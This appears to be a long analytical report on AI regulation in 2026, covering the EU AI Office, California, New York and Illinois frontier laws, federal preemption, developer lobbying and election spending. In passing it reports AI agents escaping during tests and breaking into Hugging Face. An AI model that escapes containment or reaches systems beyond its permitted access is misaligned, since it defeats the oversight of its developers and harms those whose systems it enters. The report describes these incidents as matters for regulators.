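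*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could reply that the duty to assess risks also applies to internal research, a view that appears in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Companies would find it harder to claim the exemption for a model that customers could already use. If the companies won this argument, the Office would keep its powers over released models but have little authority over some of the most dangerous work that developers do.

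In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fines, required model changes or sales restrictions under the model rules.

The ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent took effect on December 2. That day the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That law suited questions about app stores and online platforms, and its use shows that the Commission can act on AI without relying on the AI Act.

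### Legal protection and gentle enforcement

One explanation for the Office's good position is that a statute protects it. Repealing the model rules would require a Commission proposal and majorities in the Parliament and the Council. The blocking rule that France, Germany and Italy narrowly failed to use in 2023 would now help the Act's defenders, since any four countries with a large enough combined population could stop a repeal.

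But the Omnibus took only eight months from proposal to law, so the AI Act is not very hard to change when the Commission and most governments want to. The model rules survived partly because fewer European companies had a reason to fight them. The statute protects the enforcement powers well, but it can't ensure their use, because it doesn't set the Office's staff numbers or specify which cases the Commission must open.

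The other explanation is that the Office has avoided trouble by enforcing gently. Mätzler describes its supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative, and since then the Office has mostly asked questions. However, it had no power to punish anyone before August, and four months is a short time to investigate and fine a company. With 72 people in the two main teams, the Office might have moved slowly even if nobody in Washington had objected. The Commission also fined Google in July despite Trump's threats, which suggests it does not always back down.

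The Office might also lose its supporters if it enforces the rules gently. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups asked the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve." The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained about Europe's silence after the Hugging Face attack. In November, Pour Demain, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on developers' own reports, and wanted the EU to be able to check those reports. These groups have far less money than the developers and will find it hard to keep defending an Office that never acts on its findings.

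The Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long a case might take. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. If it opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and moves at the same speed, it will reach a decision in early 2029, in the last year of the current Commission's term.

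## State AI regulators and the threat of federal preemption

American states have passed binding AI safety laws, while Congress has passed none. Several of these laws leave enforcement to existing offices, and Congress can override all of them. The most ambitious plan for a state AI agency failed before federal preemption became an issue.

### The board that California never created

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by very large AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm.

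California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the agency that the bill proposed as of June of that year. The Frontier Model Division, supervised by a board of five, was to accredit auditors, collect incident reports and publish anonymized safety reports. The division could also have changed the computing threshold as the technology advanced, and charged developers fees to cover its costs. The attorney general would have taken violators to court.

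The Division quickly became a main target of criticism. In July, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to eliminate it. The company argued that the Division had no experience building frontier models, would be setting standards in a field without established practices, and might pursue a "political agenda." It wanted developers to choose and publish their own safety plans, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic had a point about expertise, but a state can hardly acquire it without hiring people to do the work. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, since a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

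Wiener dropped the Division from SB 1047 in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the change to worries about "excessive institutional overhead." The table compares the two versions of the bill with SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

| | SB 1047 in June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
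| Public body | New Division under a board of five | Board of nine, approving an existing agency's rules | Existing offices only |
| Outside audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the Division within 72 hours | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Who could change the computing threshold | The Division | The existing agency, with the board's approval | The legislature |
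| Fees on developers | Yes | No | No |

Although the amendments weakened parts of the bill, they would have started audits two years earlier and made the rules for auditors binding. But the board would have had no staff of testers and no income of its own. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members and could have dismissed them at any time, so a hostile governor could have replaced the majority in a day.

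These concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic (2024) moved to cautious support, writing in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It still disliked the powers that remained with the existing agency. OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, according to Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI.

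Some of the opposition came from Democrats in Washington. Eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 15. Four days later, after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that the bill still had "substantial problems." Zoe Lofgren, who led the first letter, was ready in 2026 to vote for $100 million a year for the federal testing center. Her two positions are compatible, since she may think this is a job for the federal government, but they show that a supporter of one AI regulator can oppose another.

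The bill's supporters included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and dozens of current and former employees of the leading developers. Both houses passed it by large margins, although James Q. Wilson's theory suggests that a bill with diffuse benefits and concentrated costs should struggle in the legislature. Its opponents won because they needed to persuade only Governor Newsom, who vetoed it on September 29.

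In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned the new board only when describing the bill and did not give it as a reason for the veto. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in dangerous settings, which could give the public "a false sense of security." He also said that any California rules should rest on evidence, and cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the right approach. Less than two years later, the White House told that institute's successor to stop publishing its assessments.

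### Existing offices instead of a new one

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relies on existing state offices instead of creating a new regulator. It requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The attorney general can seek penalties from developers that don't comply. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

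The legislature narrowed even this bill. It removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and struck out the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The committee says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

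SB 53 is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. Developers choose what goes into their safety frameworks, the state mainly penalizes them for failing to disclose information or making false statements, and they must report most incidents within 15 days, as Anthropic proposed. Anthropic endorsed the bill, although it leaves out the other half of the company's proposal, which was to make developers liable if their bad plans contribute to a catastrophe.

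Using an emergency office has a political advantage, because nobody will campaign to abolish it over AI. But the office can also neglect its AI work without endangering itself, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission was able to wind down its separate trucking units. The Frontier Model Division, by contrast, would have had staff whose careers depended on the job and who would have defended its budget. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone is acting on them.

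### Private verifiers and the problem of who pays them

In 2026, California moved further from the idea of a state agency with two laws. SB 813 relies on private verifiers to judge whether AI systems are safe enough, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported them, although each had objected two years earlier to a public body with similar duties.

The idea behind SB 813 is easiest to follow in Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposes a scheme with four parts:

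1. The government authorizes several private bodies to certify AI developers, and oversees them.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies.
3. The body checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands.
4. A certified developer gets protection from some lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor political choice. Private bodies can pay more than a state and change their methods without a year of rulemaking, and competition among them would show which methods work. He wants certification to cover whole companies, not just individual models. Developers now change their models almost weekly, so a rule based on training size soon goes out of date, which is a good criticism of laws like SB 53.

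The lawsuit protection persuades developers to take part, but it is also what critics dislike most. The AI Now Institute described an early version of SB 813 as letting companies "self-certify" their models and use the result as a legal shield. "Self-certify" is unfair if an outside body does the certifying, but a developer that can choose among several verifiers still has reason to choose the most lenient, which gives verifiers that want customers a reason to be lenient.

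This is worse in a market with very few customers. If a verifier has four clients who each pay $3 million a year, failing one of them puts a quarter of its income at risk, and the other three will notice. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, yet Arthur Andersen still approved Enron's accounts. After that scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Even with a public register of auditors, somebody still has to check their work.

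A state can reduce the dependence without a large agency. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. A state could do the same with AI verifiers, although random assignment would help less with only three or four of them. It would also remove the choice of verifier that Ball's competition depends on.

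Private verification also changes who will defend the system. Verifiers earn their living from it, so they will lobby to keep it, as accountants do for audits. They are more dependable supporters than SB 1047 had. But they want to keep their fees and clients, and they might lose both if the standards are strict.

### New York's office

New York came closest of any state to creating a real AI safety regulator. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the amendment brought the law closer to California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also notes that the final law does not include the yearly independent audit that the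 earlier text required.

New York kept the new office, though. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. As IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, it can write rules to implement the law. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers have to do the following:

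- register with DIGIT and file a disclosure statement at least every other year;
- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases;
- send DIGIT a summary every quarter of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The third duty also applies to smaller frontier developers. The public can report suspected incidents too, and DIGIT must publish a report every year. That gives it a way to show people what it does, which the federal center has lost.

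DIGIT can enforce some of the duties itself, and the attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue. The law also doesn't require a model to pass any test before release, so the office depends mostly on disclosure and on companies' fear of bad publicity.

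DIGIT was still very small in the autumn of 2026. Marc Gilman, whom Hochul named in September as deputy director for the RAISE Act, was its first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Hochul said that more staff would follow, and used the announcement to attack President Trump and Congress for ignoring AI safety. She therefore benefits politically from supporting DIGIT, at least while Washington does little, but the next governor may not see the same benefit.

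DIGIT may not need many testers of its own, because a research center that Hochul opened at Binghamton University in November will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the university center has $55 million in donations and capital. That is more than five times the federal center's yearly appropriation, though the money is presumably meant to last several years. The university center has no stated right to examine unreleased models, so it may have to ask developers for access, as the federal center does.

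### What happens when one of five payers leaves

DIGIT's money comes from the companies it oversees. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that large frontier developers will pay a "pro rata assessment" toward the department's costs, meaning that the department divides the cost of the work among them.

Suppose that the office costs a fixed $10 million a year and that five companies have to pay for it. The department might divide the bill equally or in proportion to revenue. The table shows both methods, with payments in millions of dollars and invented revenues that total $100 billion.

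| Company | Revenue | Equal shares | Equal shares after E drops out | Shares by revenue | By revenue after E drops out | By revenue after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 2.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 5.03 | – |
| B | $25 billion | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 5.00 |
| C | $15 billion | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 3.00 |
| D | $9.4 billion | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.88 |
| E | $0.6 billion | 2.00 | – | 0.06 | – | 0.12 |

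If E's revenue falls below $500 million, it no longer counts as a large developer and stops paying. Everyone else's bill then rises by 25% if shares are equal, or by 0.6% if they are based on revenue. But if A leaves, everyone else's bill doubles under the revenue method. In general, when a company that paid a fraction *s* of the total leaves, the others pay 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before.

Equal shares would also be a heavy burden on company E, which would pay $2 million, or about 0.3% of its revenue, and could avoid the whole charge by earning slightly less. Dividing the charge in proportion to revenue mostly removes the incentive to earn less, but it makes the office's finances depend on the largest company.

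A company would be unlikely to leave New York just to avoid the charge. It might more plausibly stop training frontier models or merge with a rival. The revenue test counts affiliates, so it would usually still cover a small laboratory inside a large group.

These payments would be a small burden for the companies, since even $5 million is only 0.01% of A's revenue. Developers who dislike DIGIT will therefore probably object more to its requirements than to its charges. The charges help the office in the state budget because it doesn't take money from schools or hospitals. However, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the payers have some reason to want the agency kept small. Federal preemption would be far more serious than losing one payer, since it could free all five from paying at once.

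### Illinois and the audits of 2028

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has rules on safety frameworks and incident reports similar to New York's. It goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028, a provision that California and New York dropped.

The audits will be the first test of whether the auditors' dependence on developers matters in practice. The law's delay gives developers time to prepare and lets a market for auditors develop. It also gives Congress a year to cancel the requirement before any company has been audited, when there will be no findings to support it and no auditors with much to lose from its repeal. Once developers have paid for audits and found them bearable, abolishing the requirement will be harder to justify.

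### Ending a regulator without abolishing it

Preemption would leave an office like DIGIT legally in place, but if federal law displaced the duties it enforces, developers could stop registering and reporting. The basis for the assessments would probably disappear too, and the legislature would then have to fund an office with little to do or close it.

State AI regulators are vulnerable to federal preemption because their political support is concentrated in their own states. New York's voters, legislators and governor can each protect DIGIT from the others, but they have little influence over a majority in Congress. A developer that fails to block regulation in New York, California and Illinois can still lobby for a single federal law that would override all three states' laws.

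Opponents of state AI laws have so far struggled to get Congress to preempt them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of preemption tried again in the annual defense bill at the end of the year and failed. State officials defended their laws effectively because they have influence with senators of both parties and don't want to lose their powers, whatever they think about AI. Preemption clauses in later federal bills had not become law by early December 2026 either.

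### The executive order of December 2025

After Congress refused to preempt state AI laws, Trump issued an executive order against them on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws, and directed the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to deny states with those laws some federal broadband money.

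Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force to her staff on January 9, 2026. Its "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). She wrote in her memo that the department could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

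The first two arguments look weak against the frontier laws. Hardly any federal regulation of frontier models exists that could override them. As for interstate commerce, the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California law on pork sales even though it mostly affected farmers in other states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply equally to local and outside companies, which makes them easier to defend. A developer might do better by arguing that a duty to publish risk assessments violates its freedom of speech.

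The order does not itself cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts it with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress displaced state rules. Under the order, the government has to bring or join a case and persuade a judge each time. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*) that the president had "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws without Congress, and promised to sue if the administration withdrew funds from Colorado. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to block federal spending on carrying out the order.

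Since then the administration has mostly targeted other kinds of AI law. In July 2026 it published a proposal aimed at state laws it considers ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which Colorado had already repealed. In August the Justice Department supported xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on technology that creates fake nude images of people. According to *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026), it did so through a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a case between other parties.

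There is no public sign that the department has sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, or that any state has lost federal money because of one. This may be because those laws require so little. A legal challenge is easier to bring with the support of a company that the law has harmed, and the largest developers have either endorsed such laws or prepared to comply. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 also made it a bad time to argue in court that developers should not have to report incidents. If the laws have gone unchallenged because they require little, their weakness has protected them but also makes them less useful.

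In November the Justice Department created a new task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force will also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Nothing indicates that it replaces the department's existing group that challenges state AI laws.

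### Attorneys general

By early December, California's law had been in force for eleven months, and companies were preparing for the New York and Illinois laws to start on January 1. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advised developers to assign staff and prepare their filings, which suggests that no court had suspended New York's law. It also reported that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

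State attorneys general may prove harder to stop than the new offices. On October 14, eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the attorneys general accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. They relied on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, so they did not need an AI statute or an AI regulator.

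Congress would find it much harder to displace those laws because they also cover products such as used cars and diet pills. Most attorneys general are elected, and suing a large technology company brings them attention that an office inside a financial department will rarely get. But they usually act after something has gone wrong, lawsuits can take years, and their offices lack staff who can test a model. If preemption stripped DIGIT of its powers, New York could still punish a developer for lying about safety, but it would have more trouble detecting the lie.

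## Developers, investors and chipmakers on opposite sides

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois law in May 2026, and Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed it 52 to 5. The two companies then split over a stricter bill in Massachusetts, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected that the bill would cause confusion. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposed it and that Anthropic broke with both companies.

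A regulator can therefore have part of the industry behind it and part against it, and the sides change with the rule in question.

### Where the companies stand

| | Federal testing and rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model (June 2026), through a court (autumn 2026) | Opposed a new California agency (2024); backed SB 53 (2025) and the Illinois law (May 2026) |
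| OpenAI | Wants mandatory tests without a power to block (June 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) and the Massachusetts bill (August 2026); backed the Illinois law (May 2026); wants preemption |
| Google | Lets the US center test its models (May 2026) | Its trade groups fought SB 1047 (2024); opposed the Massachusetts bill (2026) |
| Meta | Signed the voluntary White House accord (September 2026) | Set up a political fund against state AI rules (2025) |
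| xAI | Lets the US center test its models (May 2026) | Elon Musk backed SB 1047 (2024); xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on fake nudes (2026) |
| Nvidia | Chief executive Jensen Huang says market forces are enough (September 2026) | – |
| Investors behind Leading the Future | Want light federal rules | Want Congress to override them |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should have an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead. The blueprint of June 2026 falls between these positions, since it would make tests compulsory but would not require approval. OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism", in which states work out the rules first, then Congress copies them and stops the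 states from going further. This explains how the company could support both the Illinois law and preemption within about a month. The Massachusetts bill went beyond the rules that OpenAI wanted Congress to copy.

By September OpenAI was less particular about which proposal it supported. Chris Lehane, its global policy chief, said it favored the framework from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as well as a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, or "whatever we can get through," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety part of the Obernolte framework, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*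 (2026). This power is stronger than any in OpenAI's blueprint. The company may have changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, or it may have expected Congress to soften the bill.

Anthropic, which had earlier asked California to drop plans for a new agency, later asked Congress to create a power to block models. Its draft bill, circulated in the autumn of 2026, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to stop a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, provided an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Going to court is slower than having a minister issue an order, but a court has to hear the company's side, which Anthropic probably values after the export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

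The draft also included some preemption of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said this should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording. Anthropic is the developer most in favor of regulation, but it still has trouble satisfying the strongest supporters of regulation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replied that the draft fell well short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic itself had said should be required in exchange for overriding state law.

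Meta set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

### What the two networks raised and spent

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the 2026 congressional elections. One, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and campaigns for a single, light federal rulebook. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Two former members of Congress founded the other network, Public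 First, some months later. It supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Public First Action, the nonprofit in the second network, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not go toward elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs. Even with Anthropic's condition, a gift that pays for a group's lobbying and issue advertising leaves its other donors' money free for campaigns.

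| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Over $125 million in 2025, by its own account | $80 million in its nonprofit by September 2026 |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own account |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

The last three rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million of AI spending, across 68 seats. The networks' own totals may be higher because they include costs other than direct spending on candidates.

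The income figures are harder to check. Leading the Future's main committee reported raising $50.3 million in the period for which the network claimed to have raised $125 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The network's affiliates, including a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, may account for some of the difference. The network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

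### Alex Bores and other races

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Over $1.6 million from Public First for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Illinois House seat, Democratic primary | Over $1 million from Leading the Future for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
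| Four Texas House seats, Republican primaries | $1.4 million from Leading the Future | All four won or reached a runoff |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida governor | Over $2 million from Leading the Future for Byron Donalds | Donalds won |

The Illinois and Texas figures are from Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and the North Carolina figure is from *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

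Bores was a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future had announced that it would try to keep him out of Congress. He got 35% of the vote in the June primary, against 39% for Micah Lasher. The result is poor evidence that the attack worked, though it can still be used to frighten legislators. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Public First also outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and still lost. Nobody can tell whether the advertisements made Bores lose a close race or the fight made a little-known assemblyman famous enough to come second.

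Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Supporters of regulation therefore lost a specialist in Congress, but not obviously a vote.

### What election results can show about money

Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent most of its general-election money in safe seats. This may explain why its candidates won about 85% of the time, compared with about 59% for Public First's. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance would expect 42 winners even if its money had no effect, and Leading the Future had 41.

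The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). This doesn't show that money produced the victories, because donors like to support likely winners. Party also mattered a great deal. The main Republican Senate fund put 3% of its $345 million behind winners, while its Democratic counterpart put 100% of $281 million behind them. That gap reflects a good year for Democrats more than the skill of either fund. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and anger over prices and the war in Iran hurt Republicans further, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Graham's defeat in South Carolina is therefore weak evidence of a backlash against AI money in particular.

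The winners' actions in office would be better evidence, and so far the evidence doesn't favor Leading the Future. Donalds has backed the kind of state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates the group helped most, wants federal guardrails.

The spending also caused problems for the donors. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. By October, Altman was saying publicly that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

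Money can also influence politicians before anyone votes, by making them afraid to take up a subject. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks this has happened because each network rushes into any race the other enters, which turns the race into a fight about AI. He writes that some congressional leaders now encourage their members to take no position. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects the opposite, because he thinks members should fear voters more than they fear the super PACs. Both could be right about different members. Leading the Future has an easier aim than Public First, because it mainly has to prevent strict laws, which it can do with a minority in the Senate, while Public First needs majorities in both houses and a president who will sign the bill.

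Leicht reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he connects to Public First's network, ran advertisements against Trahan over the preemption clause in the draft bill she and Obernolte released in June. The draft would also have increased funding for the federal testing center, which the group had been lobbying for. The group reasoned that a better bill would come later. That may be true, but the draft was the most generous offer the center had received.

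### Whether large developers want rules that keep rivals out

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly seek regulation and that it mostly serves them, for example by keeping out new competitors. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, applies this argument to AI. It defines regulatory capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulations into a means of unjust enrichment. It argues that AI safety is especially vulnerable to capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few firms hold most of the power. Safety rules could then protect those firms and leave smaller developers and the public worse off.

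Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million regardless of the company's size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a startup with $10 million would spend 20%.

Andreessen made a popular version of the argument in a 2023 essay. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally. He thought the chief executives who asked for AI regulation were the bootleggers. His firm invests in startups, so he would gain if the rules he criticized weren't adopted, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made much the same complaint in September 2026, when he said that AI companies' requests for permission to coordinate on safety sounded like "moat digging."

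That month, President Trump tried to dismiss the warnings about AI by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. It is a good question, since the railroads came to like the Interstate Commerce Commission only when it no longer threatened their profits.

There is less empirical evidence than theory, and it mostly shows a different kind of capture. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on how the industry influences policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. But the outcomes the experts feared most were no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The interviews record expert opinion, so they can't establish how often these tactics succeed.

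Lobbying records from Brussels are consistent with the interviews. In 2023 *Time* obtained documents in which OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and so should be exempt from the heaviest duties in the draft AI Act. The company was lobbying for a lighter law in Europe at about the time that Altman was asking senators for a licensing agency. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would probably not have lobbied to weaken it, unless it expected the licensing rules to suit it better than the European ones.

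Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers have exempted small firms. The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a $2 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.4% of its revenue. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab told reporters that many of the Illinois requirements were modest for technology on this scale. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, still called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The threshold makes that criticism unfair, but it could become fair if a later law lowered the threshold or if large customers began to demand the same audits from small suppliers.

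Large developers have also fought several rules that were supposed to benefit them, including SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations. Companies don't usually spend money to stop a law that protects them from competition.

But a developer can oppose a strict rule and still support a mild one to head it off. OpenAI supported yearly audits in Illinois but objected to evaluations three times as frequent in Massachusetts. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The leading developers already do most of these things in some form. For now, regulatory capture seems to be less of a threat to startups than to the public. The more likely result is an agency that has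 only the powers the large developers accept.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. The accord is 308 words long, according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and to have internal teams and outside auditors check their work. The accord has no means of enforcement, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, though Trump called it "almost a constitution." David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that companies now replace their models within weeks.

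Amodei had proposed something more demanding on September 12 in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the developers, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

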